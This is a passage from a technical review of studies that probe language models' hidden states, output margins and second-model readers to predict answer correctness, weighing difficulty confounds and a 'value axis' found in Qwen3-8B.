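In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tried both kinds of control. For the baseline test, Bulut fixed the features, statistical method and success criterion in advance, then evaluated on the test data once. Two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each made one long attempt at 89 MATH problems. The baseline included the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text and the name of the model. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as how spread out the output probabilities were and how the hidden states changed from token to token.

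On 33 held-out runs, the additions raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167, so the test could easily have missed a moderately useful signal. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 runs perfectly, so the additions could not improve on it. Fifteen summaries also discard most of what a hidden state contains, so this was a weak test of probes.

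Bulut next tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. The analysis used 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, and scored each solution by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The score, which uses nothing from the solution itself, had an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut reports that published probes range from 0.79 to 0.95.

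Among attempts at the same problem, the same score ranks every wrong attempt above every right one, so its within-problem AUROC is 0. If nine of ten attempts are right, for example, each right one scores 8/9, because eight of the other nine are right, and the wrong one scores 9/9. A pooled AUROC in the published range is no evidence that a probe detects anything other than difficulty, though this doesn't prove that any particular probe detects difficulty.

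Bulut rebuilt David's probe, which had predicted success from four tokens of reasoning, to test whether it could separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. David had used one attempt per problem. Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and ran the text through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states. At four tokens, the AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527, based on 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. Bulut repeated the test at nine later positions, up to 512 tokens, and the within-problem score never exceeded 0.53.

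A result near chance after four tokens partly follows from the setup. Two attempts that open with the same four tokens have identical hidden states at that point, so no probe could separate them. Even a perfect estimate of success would score 0.5 if all attempts at a problem were still equally likely to succeed. The result is therefore strong evidence against calling David's early forecast a self-assessment of the attempt, but much weaker evidence that the model never makes such an assessment.

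The reconstruction's results also differ from David's after the first few tokens. Its pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and stayed around 0.55 to 0.58 from token 32 onward, whereas David's stayed near 0.8 past token 100. Bulut suggests that the hidden states reflect the prompt at first and that this influence fades. David's 512-token limit, which rewards a probe for predicting length, may also explain the difference. The two studies also used different models.

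After seeing these results, Bulut looked for a signal that the rebuilt probe might have missed. He trained one probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, which removes most of the information about difficulty. This probe was at chance at four tokens, reached 0.556 at 32 tokens and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions. Separate probes for each problem did well from the start on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92, but those problems held only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of the three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little or no reasoning. The third result is less convincing, since the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76 even with shuffled labels.

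### A signal that remains in a looped model

Kirin found a stronger early signal in Ouro-RLTT, the 2.6-billion-parameter model that applies its layers four times to every token. Kirin's earlier tests had mixed forecasts with checks of answers already written, so the new test had to exclude text that stated an answer. A program searched each response for phrases such as "the answer is C", for boxed answers, and for the question's statement after a word like "therefore". Kirin set these rules before generating any data.

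The length of text to read also had to be chosen without knowing which responses were right. Kirin used the first 48 tokens, the longest opening at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet given an answer, and excluded the responses that had. Kirin read 20 of the openings and found no answers. The program that checked for answers missed one bold-type format, which let through 15 responses with answers. Excluding them barely changed the result.

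The AUROC of 0.758 mentioned earlier comes from 412 held-out responses to logic questions. The probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen reached only 0.515. The difficulty of the questions could account for much of this gap, because the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt reached 0.686 without any hidden states.

Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions from the two hardest levels and planned the analysis in advance. Six facts about the question, together with the token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Combining all of them gave 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the question facts and token probabilities has an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no real improvement.

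The within-question test on the new set was more favourable. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. These pairs came from only 43 questions, but the probe's figure was 71% in a later count of all 237 pairs in the set and 68% on the first set of questions.

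Much of this signal seems to reflect how early a response gives its final answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong response gave its final answer earlier than the right one, and the probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly. It ranked only 52% of the other 52 pairs correctly. Almost all of the answers came after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so the probe was still predicting something, but it may have been predicting that the model would answer too soon. A simple classifier given the same opening text did about as well on these pairs.

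Kirin calls two attempts to repeat the result unresolved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. This interval includes chance but excludes an effect as large as the one on logic. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a related model of the same size without the final round of reinforcement learning, the probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Fewer than half of that model's responses stated a final answer. Kirin had to cut the responses off at 32 tokens, when the model was usually still adding invented options to the list in the question.

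### At the end of the reasoning

A probe that reads the end of a reasoning trace can use much more of the attempt. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on the hidden state just before the final answer and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with ten attempts at each question. Qwen3-14B had both right and wrong attempts on 1,019 questions, and the probe's within-question AUROC on these was 0.650. For Ministral-3-8B, it was 0.637 on 1,012 such questions. The intervals are narrow because the samples are large, and they are well above chance.

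The scores are still modest compared with the pooled ones, and counting how often each answer occurred among the ten attempts did about as well, scoring 0.637 and 0.669. However, the count requires ten attempts, while the probe uses only one. One possible explanation is that the probe detects how strongly the model favors its answer. This would fit Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes can predict how many different answers a model will give.

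Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B to state the probe's score as its confidence. This reduced the calibration error from 0.542 to 0.113, averaged over the three datasets not used in training. When they instead gave all attempts at a question the same average score, the error fell further, to 0.099. The differences in the probe's scores between attempts at the same question apparently added more noise than useful information for calibration.

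| Text read by the probe | Model | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Questions with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, MATH (Bulut) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.849 | 0.496 | 22 |
| 512 tokens, MATH (Bulut) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.547 | 0.497 | 21 |
| 48 tokens, logic (Kirin) | Ouro-RLTT 2.6B | 0.683 | 0.740 | 43 |
| 96 tokens, GSM8K (Kirin) | Ouro-RLTT 2.6B | 0.632 | 0.53 | 93 |
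| 32 tokens, logic (Kirin) | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.653 | 0.57 | 74 |
| All reasoning, TriviaQA (Xi and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 0.948 | 0.743 | 266 |
| All reasoning, SimpleQA (Xi and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 0.705 | 0.561 | 158 |

### Why the results differ

Bulut's and Kirin's results are compatible because they concern different points in different kinds of solution. Kirin limited responses to 448 tokens, so 48 tokens was at least a tenth of each one. Bulut's attempts could run to about 32,000 tokens, so even 512 tokens might cover only the opening. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect of position in output probabilities. The certainty of early tokens helped to rank questions by difficulty but was close to chance for comparing attempts at the same question. The signal for comparing attempts was weaker and concentrated near the end.

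There may also be little to detect early in an attempt, because the outcome is still open. Bulut cut off Gemma's and Ministral's attempts at various points and had the models continue from each point several times. Of 148 partial solutions whose first four continuations had mixed results, 55 had three to five successes after all eight. If a partial solution has an even chance of success, a good estimate should be near 50% and can't predict which continuation will succeed.

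The probes also differed. Kirin averaged hidden states over the text and combined three layers from all four loops, while Bulut followed David in reading the last four tokens at the final layer. Xi and colleagues got their best results about 60% to 65% of the way through the network, so a probe on middle layers might find more in Bulut's data.

The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Kirin's signal was strongest where the wrong response opened with its answer, and two of Bulut's three exceptional problems had failed responses that skipped most of the reasoning. Kirin found no clear signal on GSM8K, where right and wrong responses hardly differed in how often they answered early. Both studies may have detected the same habit of rushing, which is common on Kirin's logic questions and rare in Bulut's mathematics. A hidden state that reflects rushing could predict failure without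 containing any estimate of success.

A few questions can dominate the result. Kirin's 74% is based on 43 questions. Bulut's average gives more weight to problems with more failures, so the three exceptional problems hardly affect it.

### Which claims hold up

David's claim fares worst because the four-token forecast disappears in Bulut's reconstruction when attempts at the same problem are compared, although nobody has run this test on David's own model. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about the first reasoning step, with an AUROC of 0.79, but applies the within-problem test only to complete solutions.

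Zhang and colleagues' high scores for intermediate answers are also pooled across questions. Bulut predicts that they will shrink substantially under the same control. That seems likely, though the scores probably won't fall to chance, since those probes read an answer the model has just given. The pooled AUROCs of Gnosis, the network that reads a whole response, have the same weakness.

Claims about choosing between finished answers are better supported. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares only answers to the same question, using 1,000 sampled answers for each. In three models, a linear probe on the hidden states of question and answer ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on the models' outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. Orgad and colleagues also held the question fixed when choosing among 30 answers, as did ReProbe when choosing among ten solutions, though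 ReProbe's gain was small. Lu also compared answers to the same question but found that the probes mostly followed the model's own verdict, so a signal can pass this control and still be wrong when the model misjudges its answer.

A within-question comparison needs both right and wrong answers to the same question, so it excludes questions that the model always gets wrong. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, only 266 of 1,000 questions had both. To test a probe on questions that the model always gets wrong, researchers have to compare the wrong answers with right answers to other questions of similar difficulty, which again requires a good measure of difficulty.

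## Comparing hidden states with text and output probabilities

A signal that separates right from wrong attempts may also appear in the text of the answer or in the probabilities of the output tokens, which many programs that run language models report. Several studies have measured how much information hidden states add to the text and probabilities.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logic problem and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a reversed negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

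A linear probe separated valid from corrupted conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures missing from its training data. It would be natural to conclude that the model knows far more than it says and that only a probe can get at this knowledge. But most of the information was already in the model's output scores. When the model can answer only YES or NO, its choice depends on the logit margin:

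margin = logit of YES − logit of NO

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Without a probe or training, the margin ranked valid conclusions above corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was generally smaller for corrupted conclusions, but never by enough to change the model's answer from YES. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Suppose the margin is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for a corrupted one. Both are positive, so the model answers YES to both. Subtracting 2.9 from each gives 0.5 and −0.5, which makes both answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted the number to subtract on 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The fitted number was always close to 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked just as well and needs no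 labels, but it assumes that half of the conclusions are valid.

No better choice of threshold would have helped much. The average margins for valid and corrupted conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If the margins in each group follow a normal curve of the same width, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, then

AUROC = Φ(1.72 / √2) ≈ 0.89

best possible accuracy = Φ(1.72 / 2) ≈ 0.81

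The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, about 9 points higher than the margin's. So the hidden states contained more information than the margin, but the gap was much smaller than the 40 points that a comparison with the model's answers suggests.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as the correction. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly similar. The examples seem to have mostly removed the bias towards YES. That bias did not come from training the model to please its users, since the version of Qwen3-0.6B without such training already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations.

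The larger models in the family had little or no offset:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice of YES or NO only | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen3-4B in free responses because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model, but only by 0.010 and 0.008 in the others.

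Part of the probe's success did not depend on whether the conclusion followed from the premises. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B still reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without its premises, probably because many of the edits made the sentence implausible. When the corrupted conclusion kept the same words but swapped their roles, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

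The experimenters supplied all of these conclusions, so the corrupted ones were not the model's own errors. Qwen3-4B's only errors of its own were 82 wrong verdicts, and the probe was right on 63.4% of those items. But the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, implies that the probe was also wrong on about 30 items that the model judged correctly.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

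Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers may carry no information about the truth. In the miscalibrated regime, the margin ranks the items well but an offset puts them all on the same side of zero, so one number can repair the answers. In the concealed regime, a probe does well while the margin is near chance, and recovering the verdict requires access to hidden states. In the absent regime, both are near chance and there is nothing for such access to recover. (A linear probe can miss a signal, so "undetected" would be a safer word than "absent".)

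Villuri and colleagues tested this scheme on a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. No wrong answer looks implausible, because each wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every statement. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which they classify as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

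The short paths show that the regimes can overlap. The signal there was weak, and the margin's lead over chance was less than half the probe's, so concealment played a larger part than in the logic task. The scheme also does not cover at least one kind of failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that did not, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The ranking was almost perfect but reversed, so changing the threshold cannot fix it.

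### Answers the model writes itself

When the models wrote their own conclusions, simple features of the text predicted errors better than probes on hidden states did. Villuri and colleagues had two language models grade the conclusions, then compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features, such as the answer's length, format and completeness. For Qwen3-4B under strict grading, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to detect from the text. Hidden states also encode length and format, so the probe probably did worse because it relied on cues that did not generalize to new problems.

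Grading by keyword overlap made the probes look more competitive, at 0.856 against 0.870 for the text features. An answer's wording partly determines whether it contains the expected keywords, so a probe can predict the grade from the wording without detecting any error.

This result may not extend to short factual answers, since "Columbia" and "Charleston" have much the same length and format. For such answers, the question is often the better predictor of correctness. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reduced each question to its names and nouns and probed the models' hidden states for this stripped text. On three sets of factual questions, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their lead over chance. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) likewise concludes that, once the effect of the question is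 removed, models' awareness of their own errors contributes much less to hallucination prediction than earlier work reported. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best features of the prompt, but the results varied by more than that across parts of the data.

Kirin found some contrary evidence after adding the hidden state at the end of the question to the baseline, to account for what the model had computed before it began to reason. The hidden states of the first 48 tokens of reasoning still raised the AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089). The opening of an attempt therefore held some information that was not linearly readable at the end of the question. However, a classifier given only the text of the opening chose between attempts about as well.

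How much hidden states improve error prediction depends heavily on the baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output-based signals before adding hidden states. The gain was small on one dataset, where the combined baseline was already strong, but hidden states helped on multiple-choice questions. If the baseline omitted information from repeated sampling, the gain could look larger even though the combined predictor was worse. A large gain over a single output probability is therefore weak evidence that the information exists only inside the model.

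### Facts ranked correctly but not stated

*Inside-Out* measures a model's knowledge of a fact by comparing only answers to the same question. For a given scoring method, the measure is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, much like a within-question AUROC. If this share is higher for a probe than for every score based on the model's outputs, *Inside-Out* calls the difference hidden knowledge. A threshold offset cannot explain the difference, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the share unchanged.

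The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Its output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked to judge the answer. The last score was always the best of the three, but the probe did better in every combination of model and type of fact. The relative gap averaged 40% but differed greatly between models, at 57% for Gemma-2-9B and only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

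One of the questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. But the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it would have rejected every candidate.

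Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, so the researchers added it to the list of candidates. For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Selecting the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the missing reference answers had been included among the candidates.

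These results are the best evidence here for concealment, but they may overstate it. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four types of fact, while the output scores had no training. The probe could have learned, for instance, that a product's name often includes its manufacturer's name, which would favour Volvo over BMW without any knowledge of buses. As in Orgad and colleagues' test, the probe also only had to rate a right answer that was already there.

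*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the correct answer can be recovered from a model's hidden state when the model answers incorrectly. In one condition of a task with about 50 possible answers, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases in which the model itself had chosen a wrong candidate, compared with about 2% expected by chance. However, if the correct answer was often the model's second choice, the output probabilities would have revealed it too.

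### Corrupted steps that stated confidence misses

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number one too high or ten times too large, and let the model continue. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In all five cases, a linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on types of error missing from the probe's training data.

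Measures based on output probabilities did much worse; the best one in each case had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify errors either. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence, the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at both. Without extended reasoning, they never expressed doubt in their text.

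However, Goel and colleagues inserted all of these errors. The probe therefore detected mistakes in text the model had received, and a reader with a calculator could have found them too. The weak results for output probabilities and stated confidence show only that those two measures were poor indicators of the mistakes.

The same probe also did no better than chance at predicting whether the corruption would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53. An error signal can therefore detect bad steps almost perfectly without predicting the outcome. The hidden states may still have contained information about the outcome, because the probe had learned to recognise corruption and every run in this comparison was corrupted. The models also solved fewer than a third of the clean problems, so there were few correct answers for the corruption to spoil.

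In a further experiment, the model redid the corrupted step whenever the probe flagged it. The share of flagged runs fell from at least 96% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly, so the detected corruption was apparently not the main cause of the wrong answers.

### A second model as the reader

Another way to test for private information is to have a second model of similar ability read the same text. If the first model's hidden states contain information about its errors that the text does not, a predictor built on the first model should identify those errors better than one built on the second.

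Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own answers and each other's answers to academic questions were correct. The training changed the models, so these are not probes, but the comparison is the same. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Predictor | Llama's answers, question only | Llama's answers, with response | Qwen's answers, question only | Qwen's answers, with response |
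|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every column, including for Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its greater knowledge, which helps it recognise a wrong answer. To remove the effect of ability, we can average the two models' advantages on their own answers. With the question only, this gives

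½ [(0.747 − 0.753) + (0.763 − 0.732)] ≈ +0.013

and with the response included it gives about −0.017. Neither figure suggests that the models had useful private information about their errors.

Smaller models gave similar results. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, including its own, without further training. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on its own record. The first version had about eight times as many examples, but most were about other models, so much of what it learned about their mistakes apparently also applied to its own.

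Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as each model read a question, and used every model's states to predict whether each model would answer correctly. Across all questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage in predicting its correctness. But two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detected what one model knew could also predict the other's success. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had a small advantage.

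On factual questions where two models differed, probes on a model's own states did better than probes on the other model's states, for all three models and all three datasets. They did not do better on mathematics. This fits the idea that models differ in which facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem. The advantage on factual questions also grew from the middle layers onward, where models are thought to retrieve stored facts.

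The effect is very small, though. In a later analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter model as an outside reader, Ashuach and colleagues report that Gemma's own states led by an average of 0.034 on TriviaQA, which closed 6.8% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The selection also handicaps the outside probe, because any sign that the outside model knows the answer now favors the wrong prediction. But that handicap exists only if hidden states contain some information about what a particular model knows, which is what the test was meant to show.

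These probes read only the question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, made a more direct comparison by giving several models the same finished answers. They concentrated on errors that a model repeats in all of 15 further samples, which are harder to detect. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a probe on the model's own states reached 0.792 for repeated errors and 0.925 for errors that varied between samples. The table shows how well different readers detected repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of question:

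| Model whose hidden states the probe reads | AUROC alone | AUROC combined with Qwen2.5-7B's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (wrote the answers) | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Probes on models less than half the size of Qwen2.5-7B came within 0.012 of the probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself, and probes on the larger models beat it. Tan and colleagues chose the weight of each probe in the combination on separate data. With the 72-billion-parameter reader, the best weight for the answering model's own probe was zero. Different models rarely repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. A second reader can therefore catch mistakes that the answering model represents as correct.

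Hidden states from a smaller model that reads a text may even reveal errors as well as those from the larger model that wrote it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the token at which a false passage begins in answers by Mistral-7B. Their best classifier achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.242 on the hidden states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 0.221 on Mistral's own, where chance was 0.005. However, the test contained only 57 tokens that began a false passage, and Mistral's own states did better with two of the five types of classifier.

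*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that probes on a model's hidden states as it reads another model's response can also detect whether the documents supplied with the question support that response. These probes reached AUROCs from 0.879 to 0.894, but the study did not compare them with probes on the models that wrote the responses.

Predicting whether a model will fail may not require seeing its answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) predicted whether a model would fail on an item from how often five other models had failed on it, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states. The probe is convenient because it needs only one pass through one model, but its success is poor evidence of self-knowledge when an item's difficulty for other models predicts failure so much better.

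The comparisons by Xiao et al., Ashuach et al. and Tan et al. each used one graded answer per model and question, so none compared a model's right and wrong attempts at the same question. Any private information about a particular attempt could easily affect such scores too little to notice.

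## Directions and neurons that track expected success

A probe for right and wrong answers is trained on finished attempts. Reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, has standard definitions for an estimate of success that changes during a task and for the changes in that estimate. Researchers have begun to look for both inside language models.

### Value and temporal-difference error

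Value is the expected reward from the current point onward. If a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, value equals the chance of success:

V(sₜ) = E[r | sₜ]

Here sₜ is the prompt plus everything the model has written by step t, and r is the final reward. The expectation assumes the same model continues, so a half-finished proof can have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one.

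The temporal-difference error is the change in value over one step:

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

The discount factor γ makes later success count for slightly less. We can take it to be 1 here.

Suppose a coding agent has a 0.6 chance of fixing a bug. It finds the faulty function, which raises the chance to 0.8, then overwrites a settings file that it cannot restore, which lowers it to 0.3. Finally its time runs out and the value is 0. The temporal-difference errors are

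0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2

0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5

0 − 0.3 = −0.3

Expected success falls when the agent overwrites the file, even if no test has failed yet and the agent carries on as before. The failure at the end lowers it less, because most of the drop has already happened. The three prediction errors add up to −0.6, the outcome minus the starting value.

A correct estimate of the probability of success never changes in a predictable direction. If the correct estimate is 0.8 and the next step leads either to 0.3 or to certain success, the drop must have probability 2/7 and the rise 5/7, so the average change is zero. A signal that falls in every run as the text gets longer may contain information about the probability of success, but it isn't a correct estimate of it.

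In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for internal signals that track expected success in Llama 3 70B, using reinforcement learning tasks posed in the prompt. More recently, researchers have examined whether similar signals appear in ordinary mathematics and coding tasks, where the model gets no feedback on its performance.

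### A direction built from a guessing game

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (*The Value Axis*, 2026) used a game to search for a representation of value in Qwen3-8B. A player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The user replies +1 or −1, and the player has up to five attempts before the next paragraph. The rule stays the same throughout. The player discovers it at a random point between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on succeeds on the first try.

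Qwen only read these games. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, imitating Qwen's style, because games Qwen actually played were too noisy. The 300 conversations used 50 rules, 15 about form and 35 about content (naming a gemstone, for example).

The researchers then took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfied the rule. In one of their examples, the player writes that it just ate a sandwich, adds a dash, and goes on to say that it loved it. The value axis is

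v = average over conversations of (mean hidden state after the token − mean hidden state before it)

A text's reading on the axis is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states and v. On 25 new rules, readings at layers 21 and 22 separated tokens after the split from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95.

This score is weaker evidence that the axis represents value than it appears. The tokens after the split always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that encoded position would pass the same test. The player had also learned the rule by then, and its chance of success was high both before and after the dash. The paragraph first met the requirement at the dash, so the axis could represent "done" more than "likely to succeed". The case for calling it value therefore depends on how it behaves outside the game.

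Jiang and colleagues also checked which words the axis makes more likely. The top 30 include Chinese expressions for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points", but the top two mean "other problems" and "omission".

### Readings on mathematics and code

Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 455 AIME questions and was then asked whether it thought each answer was correct, with 100 replies sampled per question. Just before the reply, the axis separated questions on which Qwen mostly said yes from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. The labels came from Qwen's own verdicts, not the answer key. Lu's four-cell experiments showed that a direction can easily track the verdict when it disagrees with the answer key, so this result supports a link between the axis and confidence but doesn't show whether the axis also tracks success.

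The reading along the axis also changes within a solution. Of 4,550 AIME solutions, 1,584 contained a phrase of self-correction such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "I made a mistake". These had lower readings on average than the rest, even when compared over the same stretch of tokens. The reading also dropped sharply just before the phrase. Question difficulty could explain the difference between solutions, since hard questions could produce both low readings and more self-correction, but it can't explain a drop within one solution.

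That drop could be a negative temporal-difference error, but it could also occur because the axis helps produce the word "Wait" whenever the preceding text usually leads to it. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring whether the chance of success really fell at that point, for example by sampling many continuations of the solution from just before and just after the drop.

Jiang and colleagues took correct solutions to 225 programming problems and made four corrupted versions of each. One had bugs written by GPT-4, one had syntax errors, one had its lines in random order, and one had its variable names cut to single letters. They presented each version as Qwen's own response. The correct version tended to have the higher reading in every comparison. Problem difficulty can't explain this difference, because both versions were for the same problem.

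However, the sizes of the gaps suggest that the axis partly tracks how well-formed the text looks, not just whether the code works. The gap was largest for shuffled lines (1.05 standard deviations) and next largest for shortened variable names (0.69), while real bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish. Shortening a variable's name doesn't stop a program from working, yet it lowered the value on the axis more than real bugs did. Qwen also didn't produce any of these flaws itself.

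### Steering along the value axis

When the researchers added the axis to Qwen's hidden states at layer 21, Qwen more often said that a partial AIME solution would turn out correct. It also said yes less often when asked whether the solution would turn out incorrect, so the axis does not simply favour the word "yes". Qwen corrected itself less often when steered upward and more often when steered downward. On the programming problems, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments when steered upward, and longer ones with rambling explanations when steered downward. Steering at several later layers had similar effects.

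This is some evidence that the signal affects later choices, as outcome-monitoring requires. But other directions can also start or stop backtracking, so the effect isn't specific to value.

None of these measures is accuracy, and in one example steering changed how much Qwen explained without making its program correct. The task is to decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Jiang and colleagues print the programs Qwen wrote with downward steering, no steering, and upward steering. All three return False for turning "21" into "12", although a single sort does it.

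### Approval as a rival to success

In the guessing game, success means getting a +1 from the user, so the game can't distinguish a success signal from an approval signal. A later experiment suggests that the axis reflects both to some degree.

The researchers trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the other. After training, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers then placed each word on the list in the model's response in turn and recorded how often the favoured word had the highest reading. This share rose from 21%, about chance, to 36.2%. The rise also appeared in ordinary sentences that contained the word.

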